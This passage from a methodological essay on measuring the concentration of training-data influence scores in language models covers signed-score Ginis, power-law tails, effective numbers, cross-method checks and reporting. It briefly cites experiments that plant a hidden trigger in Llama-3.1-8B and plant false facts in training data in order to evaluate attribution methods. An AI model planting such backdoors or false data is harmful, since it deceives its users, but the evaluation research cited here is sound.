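When scores have both signs, the choice of unit affects the total as well as the shares. Suppose the twenty documents come from ten websites, each with one positive and one negative document. The document with the largest positive score is on the same site as the one with the most negative score, the second largest is with the second most negative, and so on. The site totals are then 22, 5, 0, −2, −2, −2, −2, −3, −3 and −3.

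Adding the scores within each site leaves the net at 10 but lowers the positive total from 100 to 27. One site holds 81 percent of that positive influence, and the effective number falls from 4.43 documents to 1.43 sites. Whether to add the scores before or after discarding the negative ones depends on the purpose. A developer who can only remove whole sites should add the scores first, because removing a site also removes its negative documents.

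The same issue arises when scores are averaged across queries. A document that scores 10 for one query and −10 for another has an average of zero, so it disappears from the combined list. If the researcher sets negative scores to zero before averaging, the document's average is 5. This second average counts only the document's support for each query, rather than its net effect on all of them.

### Gini coefficients for signed scores

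Economists have the same difficulty with incomes, because businesses and investments can lose money. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, calculate Gini coefficients for the financial gains and losses of Italian households. In 2014, only 8.6 percent of households had a loss, but losses equaled 58.5 percent of gains, and the Gini was 3.38. In 1987, losses equaled 7.9 percent of gains and the Gini was 0.876. Losses inflated both figures, so negative values can distort a Gini even when it is below 1.

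The usual remedies are to drop the negative values or replace them with zeros. For the 2014 data, dropping them gives a Gini coefficient of 0.830 and replacing them gives 0.845. The gap is much larger for the made-up list, 0.516 against 0.758, because replacement turns half of the list into zeros.

De Battisti and colleagues also review a correction that keeps the negative values, which Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed in 1982 and Berrebi and Silber completed in 1985. With negative scores, the Lorenz curve falls below zero before it rises to 1. The Gini's numerator then includes the area under the horizontal axis but its denominator does not, so the Gini can exceed 1. The correction adds the same area to the denominator, which keeps the Gini between 0 and 1.

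However, the corrected index reaches its maximum whenever all the scores except the highest add up to zero or less. In the made-up list they add up to −30, so the index is 1. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, in *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income*, show how little it can distinguish with three lists of ten incomes, each with a highest value of 45.01:

| The other nine incomes | Chen, Tsaur and Rhai's index, as completed | Raffinetti and colleagues' index |
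|---|---|---|
| Nine of −5 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| One of −45 and eight of 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| −15, −10, −8, −7, −5 and four of 0 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

*On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered* (2015) also presents their alternative, which compares the list with the most unequal one that has the same positive and negative totals. In that list, one person has all the gains, another has all the losses and everyone else has nothing. Apart from a small correction for the length of the list, this is the same as replacing the mean in the Gini's denominator with the mean absolute value. Inoua defines the Gini for signed data this way, without the correction. The twenty made-up scores differ by 13.41 on average and their mean absolute value is 9.5, so the result is 13.41/(2 × 9.5) = 0.71, or 0.74 with the correction.

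These values are between 0 and 1, but they measure dispersion rather than concentration. If half of the documents score +1 and half score −1, every document has the same amount of influence, so a concentration measure should be 0. The signed Gini is 0.5 because two randomly drawn scores differ by 1 on average. The ordinary Gini of the absolute values is 0.

De Battisti and colleagues' formulas show where the 0.5 comes from by splitting the differences between scores into those among the positive scores, those among the negative scores and those between the two groups. If half of the scores are negative, the differences between the groups contribute exactly 0.5 to the signed Gini, whatever the sizes of the scores. The made-up list has a signed Gini of 0.71, so only the remaining 0.21 reflects how unequal the scores are within each sign.

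Inoua calculates that the signed Gini of normally distributed noise centered on zero is also about 0.71. This value is therefore no evidence that a list of influence scores differs from noise.

De Battisti and colleagues conclude that the Gini is no longer a concentration index when some values are negative. They suggest dropping negative values if they make up less than 1 percent of the data, replacing them with zeros if they make up 1 to 5 percent, and using Raffinetti and colleagues' index if they make up more than 5 percent. Many lists of influence scores would fall into the last category, where that index is least suitable for measuring concentration. A separate Gini for each sign would be easier to interpret.

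Inoua's alternative to the Gini, the variance divided by the average squared score, has a similar problem. It equals 1 for any list whose mean is zero, and it is 0.998 for the twenty made-up scores. To detect a heavy tail, Inoua recommends applying it to the absolute values, which gives 0.451 for the same scores.

### A power law for each tail

The tail exponent can differ between the two ends of a list, so the negative tail needs its own fit, using the same estimator with the signs reversed. In the made-up example, α is 1.04 (standard error 0.46) for the five scores above 5 and 2.29 (standard error 1.02) for the five scores below −8. The negative tail looks lighter, although five scores on each side are far too few to be sure.

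Fitting a single power law to the absolute values mixes the two tails. Suppose the positive tail has an exponent of 1.5, the negative tail has an exponent of 3, and equal numbers of documents lie beyond the cutoff on each side. The local exponent of the combined list is 2.25 at the cutoff but about 1.55 at ten times the cutoff, where most of the remaining documents are positive. The combined list doesn't follow a power law even though each tail does, and a goodness-of-fit test on a long list would probably reject the fit.

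Shifting the scores is worse, because adding a constant changes α. Adding 18 to every made-up score so that none is negative would raise the estimate of α for the same five documents from 1.04 to 2.80. The tail would appear to have a finite variance only because the zero point had moved.

Grosse and colleagues fitted only the positive tail. In Ruis and colleagues' larger model, the most positive documents accounted for a higher percentage of total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, and the same was true of the most negative documents and total negative influence.

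### Small influences that cancel

In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues describe a drawback of using only the positive scores. Part of the list may behave like a random walk, in which different documents push the completion's probability up and down at random and mostly cancel out. The positive scores in that part can still add up to a large total, which makes the denominator too large and the top documents' share too small. Grosse and colleagues therefore call their top-1-percent shares a very crude measure and suspect that the shares understate the concentration. They know of no good way to correct this, and Ruis and colleagues include the same caveat.

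For example, suppose 5 million documents have random scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001, and another 500 documents score 0.1 each. Each of the 5 million adds an average of 0.001/√(2π), or about 0.0004, to the positive total, so together they add about 1,995. The 500 add 50, which is 50/2,045, or 2.4 percent, of the positive influence.

The random scores nearly cancel when added together. Their sum is typically about 0.001 × √5,000,000 ≈ 2.2 in either direction, so the net is 50 ± 2.2, and the 500 documents account for nearly all of the expected net effect.

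| Total | Share held by the 500 documents |
|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.2% |
| Positive | 2.4% |
| Squared | 50% |
| Expected net | 100% |

The squares are less affected because squaring makes small scores much smaller relative to large ones. But the 50 percent depends on the number of random documents, and would fall to 9 percent with ten times as many.

Suppose instead that the 500 documents don't exist and the 5 million have an average score of 0.00001 rather than zero. The expected net is again 50, but it comes from a tiny tendency spread across the whole corpus. The two cases are opposites, yet their positive scores give similar results:

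| Statistic for the positive scores | 500 documents produce the net | 5 million documents produce the net |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of the top 5% | 17% | 15% |
| Effective number (order 2) | 557,000 | 1.6 million |

Influence looks diffuse in both lists. Ruis and colleagues' top-5-percent share of about 20 percent is only slightly higher than either list's, so a small group of documents could still produce most of the net effect in their data. Grosse and colleagues' top-1-percent shares of 12 to 52 percent are well above those of both lists.

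The individual scores would easily distinguish the two cases. In the first, 500 documents score 0.1 and the next highest document scores only about 0.005. A plot of the ranked scores would show this sudden drop, which the shares do not show. Real lists are harder to interpret because their scores usually fall gradually, with no gap between random and systematic influence.

The net wouldn't be a reliable alternative even in this example. If the model were exactly at an optimum and these were all of its training documents, the scores would add up to zero. The 5 million random scores would then average −0.00001, a hundredth of their standard deviation. This shift would be too small to notice in any single score, but it would cancel the 500 documents' whole contribution to the net. Removing those documents could still change the output a great deal.

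Random scores may be real effects that happen to point in different directions, so that removing any one of the documents would still change the output slightly. They may also be errors in the estimates, which contain no information about those documents. Averaging the scores over several independently trained models would reduce errors that differ between models. With 25 models, the positive total of the random scores in the example would fall to about 400, and the 500 documents would hold 11 percent of the positive influence. However, training 25 large language models is rarely affordable, and averaging can't remove errors that recur in every model.

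A check that takes less computation is to use the negative scores as a measure of the noise. If random scores are equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of documents below −0.01 estimates how many would exceed 0.01 by chance. In the example, 500 documents score above 0.01 and none scores below −0.01, so chance can't explain the 500.

However, this check assumes that the negative tail is noise, and the evidence from Ruis and colleagues suggests that much of it is not. The sources overrepresented at the top of their rankings, including code and StackExchange for reasoning questions, were also overrepresented at the bottom. When they classified documents that often appeared near either end for these questions, they found that most involved code, compared with a fairly small fraction of random documents. If the negative scores were pure noise, the documents at the bottom should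 have resembled a random sample, unless the noise is larger for code.

Ruis and colleagues also found systematic negative influence in one pair of control questions, which resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The documents' scores for the two questions had a correlation of 0.35 overall, 0.44 among the negative scores and about 0.2 among the positive ones. They suggest that some documents may generally count against the type of answer the model gave. Subtracting the negative side of a list as if it were noise would therefore remove real influence too.

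### When the net is a meaningful total

The net makes sense as a total if the scores add up to a measurable change. Nishida and colleagues designed their scores to do this. They define the influence of a batch of examples as the amount by which training on it reduces the squared distance between the model's current parameters and its final ones. They then divide this reduction among the examples so that the scores in each batch add up to it exactly. Over a whole training run, the scores add up to the squared distance between the initial and final parameters.

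An example with 3 percent of this total accounts for 3 percent of the model's progress. Negative scores belong in the total because they represent steps away from the final parameters. They are also uncommon, so the total is unlikely to be close to zero. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, up to about 1 percent of examples had negative scores for most of the first half of training, and this share rose to about 8 to 10 percent near the end.

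The exact sum depends on a simplified form of training. Nishida and colleagues also estimate the scores from saved copies of the model instead of from every training step. For a small model, the estimates correlated with the exact scores at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training, so the totals are probably more reliable for later stages.

The token scores in Masud and Parvez's study of bad medical advice also have a meaningful net. Each score is a change in a token's log-probability, and these changes add up over a text, so the net is the total change in the log-probability of the training answers. Masud and Parvez instead divided by the sum of the positive scores, so their shares describe the tokens that became more likely rather than the overall change.

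For other scores, the net score of a group of documents is meaningful if the scores are additive, as Dagli and colleagues assume for any subset of the training data. Applied to the whole training set, this assumption implies that the net score is the difference between the trained model and one trained on no data. That is a much stronger claim, because STRIDE learns only from random subsets and its penalty on non-zero scores can distort their sum.

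Even a meaningful net total is a poor denominator if it is small compared with the sum of the absolute values. If one department makes a profit of $40 million and the whole company makes $10 million, the department's share of the profit is 400 percent, which is correct but doesn't measure concentration.

### Negative weights in particle physics

Particle physicists have studied how much information remains when positive and negative contributions offset each other. They simulate collisions and give each event a weight, and the sum of the weights estimates how often a type of collision occurs. Some weights are negative because the more accurate simulations correct an approximate calculation and must subtract events where the approximation produces too many.

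Frederix, Frixione and colleagues (2020), in *On the reduction of negative weights in MC@NLO-type matching procedures*, derive the cost of these events. Suppose a simulation produces N events with weights of equal size, and that a fraction f of them are negative. The net number of events is

(1 − f)N − fN = (1 − 2f)N

The signs don't cancel in the statistical error, which is still about √N. The relative error is therefore 1/((1 − 2f)√N). A simulation with M events and no negative weights has a relative error of 1/√M. The two are equally precise if

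M = (1 − 2f)² N

A fraction f of negative events therefore reduces the effective sample to (1 − 2f)² of its actual size. The derivation ignores any correlation between positive and negative events, which would reduce the effective sample further. According to *Reducing negative weights in Monte Carlo event generation with Sherpa* (2021), a simulation needs four times as many events if a quarter of them are negative and 25 times as many if 40 percent are. *A new way of reducing negative weights in MC@NLO* (2023) reports that 30 to 40 percent of events can be negative for particularly complex processes at the Large Hadron Collider.

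*ESME stays positive* (2026) uses the symbol N_eff for the number of events a simulation needs to reach a given precision, N/(1 − 2f)², where f is the fraction of negative events. The terminology can be confusing because this number rises with f, while the effective size of an existing sample falls.

The same factor explains the effective number of 0.03 for the made-up list. If f is the negative scores' share of the absolute total, then

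(net)² / Σ sᵢ² = (1 − 2f)² × (Σ |sᵢ|)² / Σ sᵢ²

The last factor in the formula, the effective number for the absolute values, is 10.97. Negative scores make up f = 90/190, or 47 percent, of the absolute total, so (1 − 2f)² is 0.0028 and the product is 0.03.

This result would make sense in physics. If the twenty scores were the weights of simulated events, the statistical error would be about 57 and the net only 10, so the sample would be less informative than a single event with a positive weight. The number measures how precisely a random sample determines the net, not how many documents share the influence.

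This misreading is harder to notice when the result looks plausible. In the example with 500 influential documents and 5 million random ones, the effective number based on the net is 50²/10 = 250. This means that if the scores were a random sample from a much larger corpus, the estimate of the net would have a relative error of about 1/√250, or 6 percent. A reader could easily mistake 250 for the number of documents that matter.

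## Comparing the statistics and reporting a result

Once a researcher has settled on scores of one sign, all four statistics can describe the same list. For a pure Pareto distribution they contain the same information, because the tail exponent α determines the other three. If α is above 1 and the list is very long,

share of the top fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α)

Gini = 1/(2α − 1)

order-1 effective number ÷ n = α/(α − 1) × e^(−1/(α − 1))

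order-2 effective number ÷ n = α(α − 2)/(α − 1)²

The order-2 formula applies only if α is above 2. Otherwise the ratio shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

| α | Top 1% share | Gini | Order-1 number ÷ n | Order-2 number ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 0.83 | 0.0005 | 0 (in the limit) |
| 1.5 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 (in the limit) |
| 2.1 | 9% | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

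All the columns rank the four distributions in the same order, so any of them can be used to compare one Pareto distribution with another. For real lists, though, the formulas can rarely be used to convert one published statistic into another. For example, a Pareto distribution with the same Gini as Masud and Parvez's Llama token scores would put 46 percent of the total in the top 1 percent, almost five times the measured share.

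### Two lists with the same Gini

Suppose one document in a corpus of 100 has half of the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally. In another corpus of 100 documents, 51 share all the influence equally and 49 have none. Both corpora have a Gini coefficient of exactly 0.49.

| Statistic | One dominant document | 51 equal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Top-1 share | 50% | 2% |
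| Top-10 share | 55% | 20% |
| Top-34 share | 67% | 67% |
| Top-51 share | 75% | 100% |
| Effective number, order 0 | 100 | 51 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 19.9 | 51 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 3.96 | 51 |

A developer could cover half of the influence in the dominated corpus by reading one document, but would have to read 26 in the other corpus. A tail exponent would not help here, because neither list has a range of high scores to fit.

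The statistics give different results because the Lorenz curves cross. The dominated corpus has the higher top-k share for every k below 34, the two shares are equal at 34, and the order then reverses until both reach 100 percent. The Gini coefficient averages over all k, and in this example the differences on either side of the crossing cancel exactly, so the two corpora have the same Gini.

The statistics can't disagree in this way if the two lists are equally long and their Lorenz curves do not cross. In that case, a series of transfers of influence from higher-scoring to lower-scoring documents can turn the more concentrated list into the other. Each transfer lowers the Gini, raises the order-1 and order-2 effective numbers, and never raises a top-k share. The columns of the Pareto table agree because the Lorenz curves of Pareto distributions with different exponents never cross.

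### Six criteria for a measure of concentration

Hurley and Rickard chose six properties that a measure of sparsity, their term for concentration, should have, and checked 15 measures against them. The Gini was the only one with all six. The runner-up was the Hoyer measure, which rescales the order-2 number D to run from 0 for equal scores to 1 when one document holds everything:

Hoyer = (√n − √D) / (√n − 1)

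The table applies each criterion to the ten made-up scores, which have a Gini of 0.516, a Hoyer measure of 0.489 and an order-2 number of 4.43. The order-2 number falls when concentration rises.

| Criterion | Change to the list | Concentration should | Gini | Hoyer | Order-2 number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move 5 units from the top document to the next | Fall | 0.506 | 0.455 | 4.74 |
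| Scaling | Multiply every score by 10 | Stay the same | 0.516 | 0.489 | 4.43 |
| Rising Tide | Add 10 to every score | Fall | 0.258 | 0.187 | 7.61 |
| Cloning | Repeat the whole list | Stay the same | 0.516 | 0.431 | 8.86 |
| Bill Gates | Raise the top score from 40 to 940 | Rise | 0.862 | 0.971 | 1.13 |
| Babies | Add ten zeros | Rise | 0.758 | 0.682 | 4.43 |

The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning, and the order-2 number fails Cloning and Babies. Hurley and Rickard list the ratio L2/L1, which is 1/√D, as failing Rising Tide too, but this appears to be a mistake. In their own test of Rising Tide, the ratio falls from 0.657 for the list 1, 3, 5 to 0.637 for the list 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, as the criterion requires.

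Not all six properties are desirable for influence scores. Robin Hood is hard to give up, because a measure without it could show higher concentration after the top document lost influence to a weaker one. Scaling is useful because attribution methods use different units. Rising Tide makes sense if the added influence is real, but if noise has raised every score a little, the fall in concentration is misleading.

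Whether a measure should satisfy Cloning and Babies depends on the question. These criteria suit a study of what fraction of a corpus matters, but not a developer who needs to know how many documents to read. Hurley and Rickard themselves call Cloning arguable for some applications.

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also satisfy Babies. A statistic that stays the same when irrelevant documents are added must therefore change when the list is repeated, unless it fails Robin Hood or Scaling.

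Inoua's measure, 1 − D/n, where D is the order-2 number, was not among the 15 but also satisfies all six criteria, as the Gini does. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) proposes a later set of axioms and a family of measures that satisfies them, including one based on √(D/n).

They find that the Gini fails their version of Cloning, because their formula gives n/(n + 1) times the ordinary Gini. It gives 0.469 for the made-up scores, and repeating the list raises this to 0.491. Three published formulas now give different Ginis for the same ten scores: 0.469 from theirs, 0.516 from the ordinary formula and 0.573 from the version normalised to reach 1.

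### Which statistic for which purpose

The top-k share is the most useful statistic for an audit of the top documents, with k set to the number of documents that people can read. An auditor also needs the scores in nats, because a few documents could account for most of the total influence even when that total is too small to matter.

A statistic for comparing queries should use the whole list of scores. If a researcher scores the same documents for every query, the effective number is a good choice because it is easy to interpret and the researcher can choose its order to suit the question. Order 2 is better for detecting a few dominant documents, and order 1 gives more weight to the rest. The Gini coefficient is a reasonable addition, but it can miss a large difference at the top. If the Lorenz curves for two queries cross, the researcher should report that one query is more concentrated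 near the top and the other further down.

Extrapolating to unscored documents is the only purpose that really needs a power-law exponent, and the exponent is not enough by itself. Taleb and Douady give a formula for lists in which only the tail follows a power law. If the fraction of scores above x is (λ/x)^α in the tail, then

share of the top fraction q = α/(α − 1) × λ/(mean score) × q^(1 − 1/α)

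as long as the top fraction q lies entirely within the tail. The mean score comes from the whole list, so a study that publishes only an exponent for its top 500 documents has left out something that this calculation requires. For example, suppose that the 500th of 5 million scores is 50 times the mean and that the scores above it follow a power law. The top 500 should hold 1.5 percent of the influence if α is 1.5 and 3 percent if α is 1.2.

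The exponent matters even more if the whole list follows a Pareto distribution. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the top-1-percent share from 22 to 46 percent. Taleb and Douady warn that an error of 0.3 in α can raise the share by about 25 percentage points. Sample-size bias is an additional source of error.

A claim that a trait is diffuse needs the most evidence. Random noise also produces a high effective number, so a high number alone is weak evidence. If the top-k share is small for several values of k, and stays small after near-duplicates are merged, that at least rules out a few dominant documents among those scored. An experiment showing that the model also responds to many documents would make the claim much stronger.

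*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* measures how much the probability of a generated text changes after the model is trained for one further step on the k documents ranked highest for that text. For texts imitating the style of Project Gutenberg authors, the change was 98 percent with one document, 355 percent with 10 and 471 percent with 20. Random documents produced changes of 43 to 54 percent. For factual texts from a model trained on Wikipedia, the change was 134 percent with one document and 77 percent with 20.

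This contrast supports the paper's view that style depends on many passages. However, the two models learned from corpora of 2 million and 230 million tokens. The experiment also further trains a finished model, which shows what effect the documents can have but not whether they were necessary.

### Checking the result with another attribution method

A concentration statistic is calculated from influence scores, so any errors in the scores affect it too. One check is to score the same documents with a different method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

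Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, only pairs that combined a word-overlap method with an embedding method exceeded 65 percent.

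Even these figures may overstate the agreement. The prediction comes from a regression fitted separately for each query, which can reverse the order, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite order would score 100 percent. This could explain why plain gradient similarity predicted curvature-corrected scores well even though their rank correlation was negligible. For any query where the order was reversed, documents with positive influence under one method would tend to have negative influence under the other.

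Dagli and colleagues planted copies of test problems in the training data, so the right answer is known. LoGRA placed the copied text among the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores for 62 percent of the problems, and STRIDE did so for 33 percent. At least one of them succeeded for 74 percent, about the rate expected if the two methods succeeded independently. AirRep, a method that compares text representations, ranked the copied text in its top ten for 92 percent of the problems. But it did slightly better for problems that the model had not memorised (94 percent) than for those it had (90 percent), so it was finding similar text rather than measuring influence.

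Two methods can agree on how concentrated influence is but disagree on which documents are influential, or the reverse. Shuffling the scores among the documents changes which ones matter but leaves every concentration statistic the same, while squaring the scores changes the statistics but not the ranking. A comparison of two methods should therefore report the concentration statistics for each, along with the number of documents their top groups share. For embedding methods, only the overlap is informative, because similarity scores have no natural zero or total from which to calculate shares.

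### Other training runs, outputs and queries

The scores can also change when the same model is retrained. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and swapped the order of two training images. An image scored high when the network saw it early and much lower when it came later. Across random seeds, three standard attribution methods selected quite different sets of influential images.

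They proposed a method that accounts for this randomness and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned three times on data that included biased instructions. For each training example, they divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio was 64 percent lower than for LESS, an established gradient method. This is a considerable improvement, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

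Two other studies suggest that a single run can change the conclusion:

- *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning on their own responses. Three models with identical settings but different seeds showed the behaviour under study with strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. A gradient-based score was then tested on five sets of responses from these models, using a measure of how well it separated two groups, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.446 to 0.629, and for one model a fresh set of responses turned an apparent success (0.624) into a result compatible with chance (0.526).
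- *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a hidden trigger in Llama-3.1-8B and tried to find the training examples responsible. A method that compares internal representations had an average precision-recall score of 0.258 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.235. Random ranking scored 0.105.

The choice of output also matters. In the same hidden-trigger experiment, gradient similarity scored 0.095, slightly worse than random ranking, when it used the loss on the response, and 0.296 when it used the margin between the possible answers. If scores are computed for the wrong output, their concentration may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

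The choice of queries also affects the result. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated weights for 75 features of a model from different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weights were broadly similar, but any two samples shared only two to four of their top five features and 11 to 14 of their top 20. The paper ranked features rather than documents, but a top-k list of documents could be just as unstable.

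With several runs, a researcher can choose the top documents in one run and measure their share in another. This avoids a bias in single runs, where some documents reach the top partly because random errors raised their scores. Suppose a second run gives the ten made-up documents scores of 31, 27, 9, 5, 10, 3, 6, 2, 4 and 3. The top three documents from the original run held 70 percent of the influence in that run and hold 67 percent in the second, so random error alone does not explain the concentration.

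Averaging the two runs gives an order-2 number of 4.83, between the separate values of 4.43 and 5.08. If the second run had given the original scores in reverse order, the average would have had an order-2 number of 7.46. A large rise after averaging is a sign that the runs are concentrated on different documents.

Many studies can't afford this. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed because of the cost, and they list this among their limitations.

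### Retraining without the top documents

The most direct check is to remove the top k documents, retrain the model and measure its output. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removes the ten top-ranked examples for each fact and checks whether the retrained model repeats the falsehood less often. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* removes the top 500 examples and retrains with the same seed and settings.

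Even with the same seed, removing training examples can change the order and grouping of those that remain, so the experiment needs a control group. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares removing top-ranked text with removing the same number of random examples, and draws a new random order for each seed.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the expected effect. If the made-up scores are in thousandths of a nat, removing the top three documents should lower the completion's log-probability by 0.070. Suppose this log-probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two averages of m runs has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/m), so 17 runs with the documents and 17 without them would give one of 0.017, about a quarter of the expected effect.

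A drop in log-probability after removing the top documents shows that they matter, but not that influence is concentrated. To test concentration, a researcher should also remove the other supporting documents separately. The top three account for 70 percent of the positive influence and the other seven for 30 percent, so removing the top three should have about 2.3 times the effect of removing the other seven. If the two effects were similar, the top-3 share would be too high, even if both removals lowered the log-probability.

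If removing the top group has almost no effect, the scores may be wrong, or the remaining documents may contain the same information. Removing the top documents together with their near-duplicates helps distinguish these explanations.

### What to report

Readers can use a concentration statistic only if they know which scores went into it. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), a study from another field, measures how unevenly AI agents choose scientific papers to read. It defines its Gini in a few sentences, which give the formula, state that papers nobody chose count as zeros, and explain that the result is the mean of five separate Ginis rather than the Gini of the pooled counts. They also note that the Gini would be undefined for a group with no choices. A similar note from Dagli and colleagues would probably have resolved the contradiction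 in their SafeRLHF figures.

The table below lists what a study of influence scores should report. The example uses the made-up corpus of ten supporting and ten opposing documents, and its check results are also invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and output | Number of queries, the output measured, and whether statistics are averaged over queries or come from a combined list | One query; log-probability of the completion |
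| Documents | Unit, number scored, method of selection and treatment of copies | All 20 documents in the corpus; no near-duplicates |
| Scores | Attribution method, normalisation and unit | Influence functions; not normalised; thousandths of a nat |
| Signs and zeros | Scores included, totals for each sign and number of zeros | Positive scores only; 10 positive (total 100), 10 negative (total −90), no zeros |
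| Top-k shares | Several values of k, as counts and percentages | Top 1 (10% of positive scores): 40%; top 3 (30%): 70%; top 5 (50%): 84% |
| Gini | Value and formula | 0.516; ordinary formula, not normalised |
| Effective number | Value and order | 6.23 (order 1); 4.43 (order 2); 2.5 (order ∞) |
| Tail exponent | Convention, cutoff, number of scores above it, standard error and tests | Survival exponent 1.04 ± 0.46; five scores above 5; too few to distinguish a power law from an exponential |
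| Other training runs | Number of seeds, and the share that the original top documents hold in a new run | One further seed; original top 3 hold 67%; order-2 number 5.08 |
| Other method | Overlap between the top groups | Two of the top 3 also in the top 3 of an embedding method |
| Retraining | Documents removed, number of runs, predicted and measured effects, and control | Top 3 removed, 17 runs: log-probability falls by 0.052 ± 0.017 (predicted 0.070); 3 random documents removed, 17 runs: falls by 0.003 ± 0.017 |

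An abstract can't include all of this, but it can still be specific: "Three of the 20 documents accounted for 70 percent of the positive influence on the completion, and retraining without them lowered its log-probability by about three-quarters of the predicted amount."
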